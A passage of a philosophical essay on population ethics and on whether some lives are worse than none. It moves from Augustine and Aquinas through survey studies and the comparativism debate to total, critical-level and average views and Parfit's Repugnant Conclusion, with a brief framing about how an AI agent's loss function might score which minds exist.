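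Kosoy had also considered a narrower way to accommodate people who think some fates are worse than death. An AI could treat its user as a special part of the universe and adopt a loss that depends on what the user does and observes. That loss would not have to be monotone, so the user could prefer death to torment. But concern for other people's minds would still be about which programs run, and that part of the loss would have to be monotone, so a wish to spare a stranger a miserable life would have no effect. The conservative transform allows such preferences about both the user and strangers.

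## Whether any life is worse than no life

The revised theory allows an agent to want a program not to run. For an agent that cares about the mind itself, this wish makes sense only if some lives are worse than no life. Most people would say that some are, but Augustine argues in *On the Free Choice of the Will*, finished in the 390s, that even a miserable person has reason to be grateful for existing. If he is right, we should never count a mind's existence as bad, and the monotone preference is more than a side effect of planning for the worst.

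### Augustine's unhappy objector

Augustine wants to show that God did nothing wrong by creating people who would sin and be unhappy. He imagines an objector who says they would rather not exist than be unhappy, and he replies, "you lie". The objector is already unhappy but doesn't want to die, and Augustine thinks the only explanation is that the objector wants to exist.

The objector then claims to be afraid of something worse after death. Augustine answers that God is just, so nobody will suffer after death without deserving it. The objector next argues that people who already exist may cling to life, but someone consulted before existing would have chosen not to exist. The objector adds that the fear of not existing is itself part of being unhappy. Augustine replies that the happy and the unhappy both want to exist, which shows how great a good existence is, and that unhappiness prevents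 the objector from seeing this.

He adds two more abstract arguments. The first is that anyone who chooses must choose something, but non-existence is nothing, so nobody can rightly choose it. The second is that anyone who gets what they rightly choose must become better, which is impossible for someone who doesn't exist.

People who kill themselves seem to be counterexamples. Augustine says they may believe they will cease to exist, but what they feel is a natural desire for peace. He thinks a person at peace exists more fully than a person in turmoil.

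Augustine's appeal to what people want is weak because no behaviour could count against it. He takes an unhappy person's staying alive as proof that the person wants to exist, but if the person chooses death, he says they have misunderstood their own desire. People also stay alive for reasons other than wanting to exist, such as children who need them or the hope that things will improve.

Someone who wants a miserable mind not to exist prefers a world without it to a world with it, just as someone who wants no fire in the house prefers the house without a fire to the house with one. The argument that nobody can choose nothing is no better, because both people are choosing between two states of the world, not choosing an object called "nothing".

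The argument that a person who doesn't exist can't be better off is harder to answer. Philosophers still disagree about comparativism, the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. But this argument doesn't support Augustine's view. If people who never exist can't be better off than the unhappy, they can't be worse off either, so the unhappy have gained nothing by existing.

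Augustine also considers the wish that somebody else did not exist. He compares objecting to the existence of unhappy souls to thinking there should be no moon because the sun is brighter. In his view, the moon is good in its own way, and the universe is more complete with both. He ranks even a sinful soul above any physical object, just as he ranks a horse that wanders off above a stone that can't.

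Augustine's objector points out that the moon doesn't suffer from being dim. Augustine replies that the universe needs souls, which become unhappy if they sin, but that it doesn't need their unhappiness. This doesn't answer the objection, because agony, unlike dim light, is not a small amount of something good. Even if a soul is valuable in itself, its suffering could be bad enough to outweigh that value. Augustine also says that all suffering is just, but this assumes that God governs the universe, so it doesn't help someone who doubts that he does.

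### Non-existence as relief

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas considered the most extreme case, people in hell, who he believed suffer forever. Kosoy, by contrast, suggests that hell might contain no experience. In the third article of *The will and intellect of the damned*, Aquinas considers whether the damned could reasonably wish not to exist. The question is part of the Supplement to his *Summa Theologica*, which editors compiled from an earlier commentary of his. He lists as objections two of Augustine's arguments and the argument that non-existence seems to be the greatest evil because it removes everything good.

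Aquinas answers that we can think of non-existence in two ways. In itself it is not desirable, because it is only the absence of good. But it is desirable as a relief from a painful life, since, as Aristotle wrote, "to lack an evil is a kind of good". Aquinas concludes that it is better for the damned not to exist than to be unhappy. People naturally want to live, he says, but this doesn't mean they want a life of misery.

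Aquinas argues that the damned choose non-existence for what it would free them from, just as a patient may choose to have a tooth out without wanting a gap. This answers Augustine's claim that nobody can choose nothing. Aquinas grants that losing existence is very bad, but he thinks non-existence is also very good because it removes unhappiness. He considers unhappiness the greatest of evils, so for the damned the relief matters more.

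Aquinas supports his conclusion with a verse from Matthew's gospel, in which Jesus says it would have been better for his betrayer "if that man had not been born". But Aquinas's argument doesn't cover never being born. Ending the existence of someone in hell would relieve that person, whereas someone who had never been born would have had no misery to escape. To cover that case, Aquinas would have to say that the absence of an evil is good even when nobody exists to benefit from it.

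### The value of experience itself

One can agree with Augustine that existing is valuable without believing that this value always outweighs what is bad in a life. Nagel (1970) writes in *Death* that many people regard perception, desire, activity and thought as great benefits in themselves, even though they also make misery possible. In a later version of the essay, he adds that if we set aside everything that makes a person's experience better or worse, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". He concludes that a life can be worth living even when the bad elements of experience outweigh the good ones.

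Let g be the value of the good elements in a life, e the badness of the bad ones, and b the value of experience itself. The life's value to the person who lives it is then

g − e + b.

If g is 10, b is 20 and e is 25, the life is worth 5, but it would be worth −15 without the value of experience. If e is 40 instead, the life is worth −10. On Nagel's view, it takes more suffering to bring a life's value below zero, but this can still happen unless b is larger than any possible excess of suffering over happiness. Nagel doesn't say that b is this large, and in both versions he grants that enough particular evils can perhaps outweigh the general benefits of being alive.

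A longer life doesn't make up for the suffering either. Nagel thinks the good of being alive increases with time, but so does suffering. If each year contains 20 units of value from experience, 10 from other goods and −40 from suffering, it is worth −10, and fifty such years are worse than one.

Anaesthesia suggests that b has limits. A patient who accepts a general anaesthetic gives up a few hours of experience to avoid the pain of surgery, and hardly anyone thinks this is a mistake. The patient judges that, for those hours at least, the suffering would outweigh the value of experience. A torturer could make a whole life as painful as surgery without anaesthetic.

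Experiments by Caviola and colleagues offer faint support for Nagel's idea that experience itself has value. Participants considered adding a person whose life was exactly neutral in happiness and suffering, which leaves room for some further value in experience itself. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, the average rating was 4.25 if the world was empty and 4.04 if it already contained ten billion people. We would expect higher ratings if most people thought that experience was emphatically positive.

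### How many happy people offset an unhappy one

Caviola and colleagues found that participants considered adding a happy person about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. But when asked about whole populations, participants required more happiness than unhappiness. One experiment divided 474 Americans into two groups. The first group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love while the rest felt as if they were being tortured. On average, this group said about 76% of the people had to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. The second group considered a world in which everyone's life mixed the two feelings, and required people to be happy 75% of the time.

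Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love. To test this, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the people experiencing them would consider an hour of each, taken together, neutral. The average requirement fell to 62% for populations and 60% for lives. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%. So a large minority gave happiness and suffering equal weight, but enough others gave suffering more weight to raise the average.

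A third experiment, with 356 participants, varied the intensity. It used the same happiness scale as the experiments on adding one person, from −100 to +100, on which −1 and +1 were barely noticeable. The last column below shows the percentage at which total happiness and total suffering would cancel out if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happiness | Suffering | Average percentage of happy people required | Percentage at which the totals cancel |
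|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |

In three of the four cases, the participants gave suffering more weight than a simple total would. In the second case they gave it less, accepting a world in which 18% of people suffered as badly as possible and the rest were barely happy. They probably did not have this trade-off clearly in mind. Their answers moved in the right direction as the intensities changed, but by far too little.

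Caviola and colleagues asked 789 participants to choose between civilisations that differed tenfold in population, and told them to assume that resources would not run out. Participants preferred the smaller of two unhappy civilisations, averaging 5.36 out of 7, where 4 meant no preference. Their preference for the larger of two happy civilisations was weaker, at 4.39, and they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion.

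### The dispute over symmetry

In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill reported that people's judgements about creating happy and unhappy people were symmetrical. Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, objects that this is true of only one question in the study. The three-to-one ratio and the preferences about size both show that people give suffering more weight. Vinding also cites a pilot study in which 172 people imagined a button that would create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffered. The median participant would press it only if the world also contained 1,000 happy people, a ratio of 100 to 1.

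David Althaus, one of the researchers, replied to Vinding that small changes in wording had surprisingly large effects, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one study. When the researchers asked how many times more happy people than unhappy ones a world needed, the median answer was 8.5, compared with 3 or 4 under their usual wording. In another pilot, participants rated pushing a button to create one person on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). Creating a happy person averaged 4.4, and creating an unhappy person averaged 1.4.

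Those ratings may support the procreation asymmetry less strongly than they seem to. Participants also rated preventing a person's creation, with averages of 5.5 for an unhappy person and 3.1 for a happy one. If they had rated only the resulting worlds, creating an unhappy person should have been about as bad as preventing one was good. Instead, creating one was 2.6 points below the midpoint and preventing one was 1.5 above it. Participants were probably also judging the person who pushed the button, and deliberately making someone miserable is cruel.

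Stijn Bruers, one of the evaluators whose comments Reinstein reports, offers another explanation for the three-to-one ratio. The researchers asked when a world would be positive overall, but not when it would be negative. Perhaps people want a clear majority before giving either verdict. Someone who called a world good if 75% of its people were happy, and bad if 75% were unhappy, would treat happiness and suffering alike. Nobody seems to have tested this. Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none.

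A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, the researchers' own summary of the study, doubts that participants considered only the new person's life. Most of us find it hard to imagine a birth without thinking of the parents. This may have affected some answers, but participants gave their strongest ratings when the world was empty, with nobody else to benefit or suffer.

The dispute is mainly about how much weight people give to happy lives. The average participant thought it bad to add one unhappy person to an empty or neutral world, under every wording that asked about this. Similarly, in an earlier study by Dean Spears that Caviola and colleagues summarise, 69% of participants ranked a smaller population above a larger one when everyone's lives were bad, while only 35% ranked the larger population above the smaller one when everyone's lives were good.

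However, these judgements don't prove that adding an unhappy person is bad. In later experiments, participants thought it better to add suffering people to a world whose existing inhabitants suffered even more, because this improved the average. If the first result were proof, this one would also prove that a hellish world improves when it gains people who suffer slightly less. Caviola and colleagues found that participants put more weight on total welfare after being prompted to reflect, so at least some of the original answers were not considered views. Some participants also misunderstood the arithmetic. According to Reinstein's other evaluator, only 35% of participants recognised that two happy populations had the same total welfare, and only 26% recognised this for unhappy populations.

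### States that patients rate as worse than death

Medical researchers have put a related question to people with more experience of suffering. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses*, Rubin and colleagues (2016) interviewed 180 patients at a Philadelphia hospital. The patients were at least 60 years old and, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette, had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. They rated various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

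According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 69% of the patients surveyed rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death. For needing a breathing tube to live, the figure was 67%, and for needing care around the clock, it was 54%. More than 70% thought living in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death.

This is evidence against Augustine's claim that the unhappy want to exist just as the happy do, but it is weaker than it looks. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, Rubin warns against taking the answers literally. Most of the patients were not in the conditions they rated, and people often adapt to things they once thought would be intolerable. People are also more likely to overlook everything else in their lives when asked about a single condition. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients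 with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* (2012) adds that people who call a condition worse than death may not mean that a patient in it would rather be dead. Augustine would have been right to doubt some of these patients, but mistakes about conditions such as incontinence would not show that people are also wrong about torture.

A newer study, *Does context matter?* (2025), asked people in three countries to choose between descriptions of health states, then used their choices to estimate how they valued each state. The descriptions came from a standard questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and anxiety, each with five levels of severity, which gives 3,125 possible states. The percentages below are shares of those states, not of people.

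| Country | States valued below death, no further context | States valued below death, three months to live and limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom | 12.2% | 24.6% |

In each country, the share at least doubled when people imagined having three months to live with little support. The point at which life becomes worse than death therefore seems to depend on a person's prospects and support as well as their symptoms. But people valued some states below death even without that context, and even in Ireland.

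### Ending a life and never starting one

All these patients were comparing death with the rest of a life that had already begun, so it doesn't follow that they wished they had never been born. The two lives below show how much these judgements can differ. Each number is the value of a year to the person living it.

| Life | Before the turning point | After the turning point | Value of the rest of the life at the turning point | Value of the whole life |
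|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good life, bad ending | 60 years at +1 | 5 years at −4 | −20 | +40 |
| Bad start, better later | 10 years at −8 | 50 years at +1 | +50 | −30 |

The first person might reasonably want to die at 60 and still be glad to have been born. The second person has good reason at 10 to go on living, even though their whole life will contain more bad than good. If we could foresee both lives, we might choose to start only the first, yet have more reason to save the second person at the turning point.

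Nagel argues that death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away a future they would have had. Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for him or for the world, but Nagel says it was not a misfortune for the children he never had. We can therefore have a strong reason not to end a happy life without having the same reason to start one.

It is easy to confuse the value of continuing a life with the value of creating one. MacAskill asks readers to picture happy children, imagine their happiness continuing into rewarding lives, and consider whether the world is better because of their existence. Vinding points out that "existence" here could mean either that the children go on living or that they came to exist. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still say that these children should have a good future.

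Judgements about whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing are most alike for a life that is agony from beginning to end. At every moment, including the first, the rest of that life is worse than nothing, so if ending it at once would be better, it is hard to see why anyone should start it. But ending it would relieve the person living it, as Aquinas says, and if the life never started there would be nobody to relieve.

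## Whether existing can be better or worse for the person who exists

It is natural to say that never existing is better for a person than a life of agony. Comparativists think such claims can be true. Their critics reply that a person who never exists has no interests to serve.

### Preferring a world and benefiting a person

The claim that it would be worse if Tommy existed compares two worlds, and it can be true even if existing would not be worse for Tommy. Someone may prefer a world with an ancient forest without thinking that existing is better for the forest. The two-way preference likewise ranks worlds and leaves open whether any of them is better for the minds in it. So the agent in Ogren's revised theory can want a program not to run whether or not comparativism is true.

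John Broome, one of the best-known critics of comparativism, ranks worlds with different people in them without having to ask whether anyone gains or loses by existing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explain in *On the social and personal value of existence* (2015) that, on his theory, a new person makes the world better if their lifetime well-being is above a certain critical level, and worse if it is below.

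Comparativism isn't enough for a two-way preference either. Melinda Roberts, as Pummer mentions in *The Worseness of Nonexistence* (2019), accepts that never existing can be worse for someone but denies that this matters morally. Whether existence can be better or worse for someone is easily confused with whether it matters morally. Broome rejects comparativism but can still call a world with one person, tortured for life, worse than a world with nobody, because the tortured person is far below the critical level. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"* claims that anyone who rejects comparativism cannot say this.

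The two issues are connected by the person-affecting restriction, the principle that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) imagine that we can give everyone in the future either an excellent life or a hellish one. The two futures contain the same number of people, but different people, and the choice between them doesn't affect anyone alive now. If comparativism is false, neither future is better for anyone, and the restriction then implies that the excellent future is no better than the hellish one, which hardly anyone can believe. Most philosophers who have considered such cases have given up the restriction, so they can reject comparativism and still prefer the excellent future.

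### Broome's argument

Suppose Ada has a blissful life in the actual world, A. Let E be a world that is the same except that she never exists. Broome argued in 1999 that A cannot be better for Ada than E, because if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". His argument has roughly these steps:

1. If A is better for Ada than E, then E is worse for Ada than A.
2. If E is worse for Ada than A, then E would still be worse for her if E were the actual world.
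3. If E were the actual world, Ada would never exist.
4. Nothing is better or worse for someone who never exists.

It follows that A is not better for Ada than E. Derek Parfit had expressed the same worry in 1984, and Krister Bykvist has defended a similar argument. *Better to Be Than Not to Be?* (Rabinowicz and Arrhenius, 2010) quotes an old Jewish joke that life is so terrible that it would be better not to have been born, but not one person in a hundred thousand is so lucky. Sigmund Freud made a related point when he called the joke nonsensical because nothing is good for someone who is not born.

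Rabinowicz and Arrhenius note that the argument also works with "better" and "worse" swapped. If Tommy's whole life is agony, the argument implies that existing is not worse for him than never existing. Many people who are willing to deny that Ada gained by coming into existence will find this much harder to accept.

The first step is true because "worse" is the converse of "better", and the third follows from the description of E. Comparativists therefore have to reject the second or the fourth.

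### Better for her only if she exists

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the second step. "Better for" relates two states of affairs to a person, and they assume that a relation holds only if everything it relates exists. States of affairs are abstract and exist even if they don't obtain, much as a plan exists even if nobody carries it out. Ada is concrete and exists only in worlds where she lives. In A, both states and Ada exist, so A can be better for her than E. If E were the actual world, Ada would not exist, so the relation could not hold.

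Preferences work the same way. Ada may prefer her life to never having lived, but she would not have had this preference if she had never lived. Bykvist accepts this about preferences but thinks "better for" is different because it is tied to well-being.

Nobody doubts that we can compare winning a race with losing it, even though only one can happen and an outcome does nobody any good unless it happens. So a critic who objects to comparing Ada's existence with her non-existence can't do so on those grounds.

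If Ada has no well-being in E, the comparison can't depend on her being better off in A. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest instead that one outcome is better for a person than another if and only if we ought to prefer it for that person's sake. This is a fitting-attitudes analysis, which explains what is valuable by what we ought to prefer, desire or admire. They illustrate it with a guardian angel who cares only about one person. If that person exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one where the person's well-being is higher. If the person exists in only one, the angel prefers existence when the person's well-being would be positive and non-existence when it would be negative.

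They acknowledge that the analysis may be circular. If preferring something for Ada's sake means preferring what is better for Ada, the analysis explains little. We could instead take "for Ada's sake" to mean "out of concern for Ada", but a sceptic can then doubt that such concern includes wanting her to exist. The answer seems clearer for Tommy, since anyone who cared about him would wish he had been spared his life. But a couple who never conceive Ada do not seem to have shown too little concern for her. This contrast helps explain the appeal of the view that existence can be worse for someone but never better.

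Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raise another problem. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to conceive Tommy. Before they decide, they ought to prefer, for his sake, that he never exist, so never existing is apparently better for him. Once they have irrevocably decided against conceiving him, he will never exist, and never existing is no longer better for him, but it is strange that their decision should change this.

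Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that their earlier wording, about what an angel would choose, invited a misreading. On their view, the couple should presumably say only that if Tommy existed, existing would be worse for him. This is true before and after the decision, and it is all the couple need to decide. But the view has the odd consequence that a couple who spare Tommy a terrible life have not done anything that is better for him.

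For the same reason, comparativists of this kind have to weaken the person-affecting restriction. In *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, Arrhenius (2015) compares a future in which everyone has an excellent life with one that also contains many people in hell. If the first future is actual, the people in hell don't exist, so nobody exists for whom it is better. He adopts Nils Holtug's suggestion that one outcome can be better than another if it would be better for someone who would exist in at least one of them. That includes the people in hell, who would exist in the second future.

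### Claims about people who never exist

Roberts and Matthew Adler reject the fourth step. Roberts argues that a woman called Nora has no properties in a world where she doesn't exist, and that having no properties gives her a well-being of zero. So never existing would have been better for Nora by 50 if her actual life has a well-being of −50, and worse by 50 if it has a well-being of +50.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that only someone who exists can have any level of well-being, including zero. They add that Roberts seems to contradict herself, since zero well-being would itself be a property. In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, Bykvist and Campbell (2020) distinguish having a temperature of zero from having no temperature. Ice at 0°C is colder than boiling water, but the number seven is not, because numbers have no temperature.

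Zero is still useful for scoring worlds. An absent mind adds zero to a two-way agent's loss, which describes only how the agent scores the world. Unlike Roberts's argument, a two-way preference doesn't require any fact about how the absent mind is doing.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also reject the fourth step, but they agree that people who never exist have no well-being. They point out that we can talk sensibly about the further children Admiral Nelson might have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived the Battle of Trafalgar. They think that if one of those children would have had a wonderful life, we can say that never existing is worse for that child. To make the comparison, we need only decide how good a life must be to count as equivalent to never existing, and then judge whether the child's life would have been better or worse than that.

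This seems right for a child we have described in detail, but more than one possible child may fit the description. Two such children might have the same happy life and still be different people, and it would then be unclear which of them lost something when Nelson died. An onlooker does not have to settle this, because someone can want a certain kind of life not to exist without knowing whose life it would be.

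Computationalism might offer another solution, because a program exists in some sense even if nothing ever runs it. If Ada is her program, she exists in E in that sense. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz grant that the comparison would not be absurd if people were abstract objects, but they deny that people are, because abstract objects have no bodies, can't be happy or sad and can't make decisions. A computationalist could reply that Ada is happy when something runs her program. But if a mind exists only where its program runs, E contains Ada's program but not Ada, and a program that never runs can't benefit from anything.

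Pummer is attracted to the more radical idea that merely possible people exist but do not live concrete lives. Timothy Williamson has defended a general theory of this kind, on which whatever exists could not have failed to exist. If Ada's parents had never met, Ada would still have existed, but without a body or a location. There would then be someone for whom E could be worse.

Bykvist and Campbell criticise this idea in response to the philosopher Ingmar Persson. Suppose Tommy, a child who suffers terribly, had never come into existence, and a merely possible being had existed in his place. If that being is Tommy, a flesh-and-blood child could have been something without a body or a location, which they find implausible. If that being is not Tommy, how things are for it does not show how they would have been for Tommy. They also doubt that anything can be better or worse for a being that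 has never had a mind or a body.

### An argument that proves too much

In *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022), Greaves and Cusbert argue that Broome's argument must be flawed even if comparativism is false. Suppose Connie does not exist, but would have had a well-being of 20 in one possible world and 10 in another. Comparativists and their usual opponents agree that the first world is better for her than the second. But according to the fourth step of Broome's argument, nothing is better for Connie, because she never exists.

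One could reply that the first world would be better for her if either world were actual. But the second step is plausible only because what is better for someone does not seem to depend on which world is actual, and if it does not, it should not for Connie either. The first world is then better for her in any world only if it is better for her in this one, where she doesn't exist. The same argument applies to all of us, since each of us might never have existed. It would follow that nothing, not even having a headache cured, could be better or worse for anyone. At least one of the two steps must therefore be false.

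Greaves and Cusbert reject the fourth. Some sentences about a person would be true even if the person did not exist. If Tom had never existed, for example, Ameena's house would have been free of Tom. They suggest that "A is better for Ada than E" compares how things would go for Ada in A with how they would go for her in E, and does not require Ada to exist. This would allow us to compare a life with its absence, but it does not show that either is better, and they conclude only that comparativism is coherent.

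A simpler argument against comparativism survives this criticism:

A is better for Ada than E only if she has higher well-being in A than in E. Ada has no well-being in E, so A is not better for her than E.

This argument doesn't depend on which world is actual. But comparativists who accept that absent people have no well-being will reject the first line, and Greaves and Cusbert think it assumes what critics of comparativism need to prove. Bykvist and Campbell defend a similar claim by pointing out that one thing is heavier than another only if both have weight. They see no reason to treat comparisons of value differently.

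Piller (2023) argues in *Glad to be alive* that something that meets a standard does better by that standard than something that fails to meet it, even if the failure is conceptual. Ada's blissful life meets the standard of being good for her, but her non-existence doesn't, because it cannot be good, bad or neutral for her. By this reasoning, her life is better for her than non-existence. If we apply the same reasoning to a standard of badness, Tommy's life is worse for him than non-existence.

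The principle is plausible for some standards. A sharp knife meets the standard for cutting bread better than a cloud does, although a cloud isn't the right kind of thing to cut bread. But a tower meets the standard for being tall and the number seven does not, and it would be odd to say that the tower is taller than seven. Piller can reply that meeting a standard better is different from having more of a quantity. "Better for" resembles "taller" if it means "has more well-being", but it may be more like the comparison between the knife and the cloud if it is about what we ought to prefer for someone's sake.

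### The woman who almost existed

Pummer defends comparativism by comparing never existing with dying almost immediately after starting to exist. He assumes that whether something is a person can depend on how much of some property it has, such as a mental capacity. Suppose something has just enough of this property to be a person, Lucy, for one second before it is destroyed. If it had survived, Lucy would have had 80 years of good life. If death is bad because of the future it takes away, as Nagel argues, dying is very bad for her.

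Suppose the thing had slightly less of the property, so that it never became a person. If comparativism is false, its destruction is not worse for Lucy, because she never exists. Replacing the 80 years with 180 or 1,080 makes her death even worse, but the physical difference between the cases remains tiny. Pummer finds it implausible that such a small difference in the facts could make such a large difference in value, so he concludes that never existing is also worse for Lucy. By the same reasoning, if death after one second would spare Lucy 80 years of torture, never existing should also be better for her than living through them.

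Critics can question whether death is so bad for someone who has existed for one second. The loss may depend on how developed the victim's mind is, so that it is small for someone who is barely a person and shrinks gradually as personhood disappears. Pummer replies that this still implies some loss for Lucy in the case where she never exists, which is enough to refute the critics of comparativism. But the result would be limited. Unlike in Lucy's case, nothing almost became a child whose parents never meet, so on the gradual view the loss in ordinary cases of non-existence could be zero.

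### Good or bad without being better or worse

Parfit thought that causing someone to exist can benefit them even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On this view, Ada's life is good for her and Tommy's is bad for him, but neither life is better or worse for the person living it than never existing. Philosophers call these non-comparative benefits and harms. Elizabeth Harman argues, for example, that we can harm someone by creating them if their life has certain bad features, even if they would not have been better off never existing.

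The position fits the usual idea of a life worth living, which involves no comparison with never existing. Arrhenius, by contrast, thinks comparativists should define a life with positive well-being as one that is better for the person than not existing. Anyone who rejects comparativism needs another way to set the zero point of well-being.

Persson objects that a non-comparative benefit provides no basis for choosing to create someone, because if we do not create Ada, there is nobody we have failed to benefit. Bykvist and Campbell reply that it would still be true that if we created Ada, her life would be good for her. An onlooker can base a preference on this conditional claim whether or not she ever exists. Similarly, if we created Tommy, his life would be bad for him, which is enough to support an onlooker's preference that he not exist.

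Rabenberg (2024), in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, denies that there are non-comparative benefits or harms of this kind. His argument is compatible with some outcomes being better for people than others. If he is right, a critic of comparativism cannot say that Tommy's life is bad for him and must rely, like Broome, on a ranking of worlds. The converse worry is that "good for" may only summarise comparisons. Broome and others think that betterness comes first and we call something good by comparing it with something else. On their view, a non-comparative benefit needs some other alternative to be measured against.

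### One blissful life and one tormented life

Most of these positions allow an onlooker to want Ada to exist and Tommy not to.

| Position | Ada's blissful life | Tommy's tormented life | Can it support a two-way preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing can be better or worse for someone, but only if that person exists | Better for her than never existing | Worse for him than never existing | Yes |
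| Existing can be better or worse for someone, whether or not that person exists | Better for her; never existing would have been worse for her | Worse for him; never existing would have been better for him | Yes |
| Existing can be good or bad for someone, but not better or worse | Good for her | Bad for him | Yes, if what is good or bad for people makes the world better or worse |
| Only worlds are better or worse, by a critical level | Makes the world better | Makes the world worse | Yes, except for happy lives below the critical level |
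| Existing cannot be better or worse for anyone, and a world is better only if it is better for someone | Makes the world neither better nor worse | Makes the world neither better nor worse | No |

Comparativism can also support the preference. According to the Pareto principle, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If we add Ada to a world and everyone else is unaffected, this is better for her and worse for nobody, so the world is better. Leaving Tommy out is better for him and worse for nobody, so the world is worse with him in it. Someone who accepts comparativism and this use of the principle should therefore have a two-way preference. They should also think it better to add a person whose life is barely worth living, and some will take this as a reason to doubt one of the two assumptions.

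Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept comparativism but doubt that the Pareto principle applies in this way. Suppose Fiona and Georgina both exist and need the same treatment, which only one of them can have. Fiona would have a lifetime well-being of 70 with the treatment and Georgina 69, and whoever goes without it would have 0. Fairness seems to require giving each an equal chance. Now suppose neither exists, and we can create either Fiona at 70 or Georgina at 69. Hardly anyone would think it unfair to Georgina to choose Fiona every time. They conclude that the good we do someone by creating them may not have the same moral force as the good we do someone who already exists, although they don't explain the difference. If they are right, existing may be better for Ada and yet give an onlooker little reason to prefer a world with her in it.

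They also question whether well-being should decide these comparisons. They describe a man whose life is mostly struggle and suffering, but who has treated others well, pursued noble aims and faced adversity with courage. If a neighbour told him his life was not worth living, he could reasonably be insulted, since he may think his existence is valuable even though his well-being is very low. An onlooker who preferred a world without him because of his low well-being would make the same mistake as the neighbour. But if we went by people's own views instead, new members of a sect that believes its existence fulfils God's plan would count as more valuable than equally well-off people who think less of themselves.

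## Counting happy lives for and unhappy lives against

Someone who wants happy minds to exist and unhappy ones not to can give every life a number and add the numbers up. If 0 is the point at which a life becomes worth living, each happy life raises the total and each unhappy one lowers it. This is the total view, the simplest theory that counts happy lives for and unhappy lives against. Its critics point out that enough people with lives barely worth living would have a higher total than a smaller population in bliss. Since Parfit posed this problem in 1984, philosophers and economists have proposed many other ways to score populations, and several of the best known drop part of the preference for happy lives and against unhappy ones.

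### Totals, critical levels and averages

Critical-level views, as Thornley defines them, subtract a positive constant c from each person's well-being before adding. If a population has n people with well-being u₁ to uₙ, its value is:

Total view: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
Critical-level view: (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)
Average view: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Suppose c is 10.

| Life | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
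|---|---|---|
| +50 | +50 | +40 |
| +5 | +5 | −5 |
| −30 | −30 | −40 |
| All three together | +25 | −5 |

Both views count the life at +50 as a gain and the life at −30 as a loss. They disagree about the life at +5, which is worth living but falls below the critical level. The critical-level view, developed by the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, gives a negative value to a huge population of such lives. It therefore matches the two-way preference for every unhappy life, but only for happy lives above 10.

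The average view departs much further from the two-way preference. Suppose nine people live at −50 and a tenth joins them at −20. The newcomer's life is worse than no life and nobody else benefits, but the average rises from −50 to −47, so adding the newcomer counts as an improvement. Adding a person at +60 also counts as a loss if everyone else is at +80.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls it uncontroversial that adding people with negative well-being makes a population worse. He quotes a case that Parfit used against the average view. In this case, sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and truthfully promise to make any new children suffer slightly less than their parents. The average view implies that people ought to have those children.

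The problem grows with the size of the world. If a million people live at −50, adding a thousand people at −20 raises the average by about 0.03, while adding ten people at +100 raises it by only 0.0015. The average view therefore ranks adding the thousand miserable people above adding the ten blissful ones. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves more generally that if a large enough population already exists and its average is below zero, for any group of happy people there is a larger group of unhappy people whose addition is better on the average view.

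The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise that multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population but never exceeds a fixed limit. It works much like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones. Arrhenius shows that, under this compromise, adding happy lives can still count as a loss and adding unhappy lives as a gain.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

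The case for the total view rests on more than the appeal of adding up the value of lives. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox leads to a similar result without assuming that the value of a population is a sum.

| Population | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 at 100 and 100 at 20 | 12,000 | 60 |
| B | 200 at 70 | 14,000 | 70 |

A+ is A with another hundred people, whose lives are worth living and who take nothing from the first hundred. Adding them does not seem to make things worse. B has as many people as A+, with higher total and average wellbeing and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. If A+ is no worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B seems better than A, even though everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.

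One such step may not be very troubling, since a life at 70 is still good. But we can repeat it, each time doubling the population and reducing everyone's well-being by 30%. After thirteen rounds there are 819,200 people, each with a well-being just below 1, and by the same reasoning this population is better than the original hundred people at 100. This leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Such a life might contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh its agony, or it might contain little besides assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

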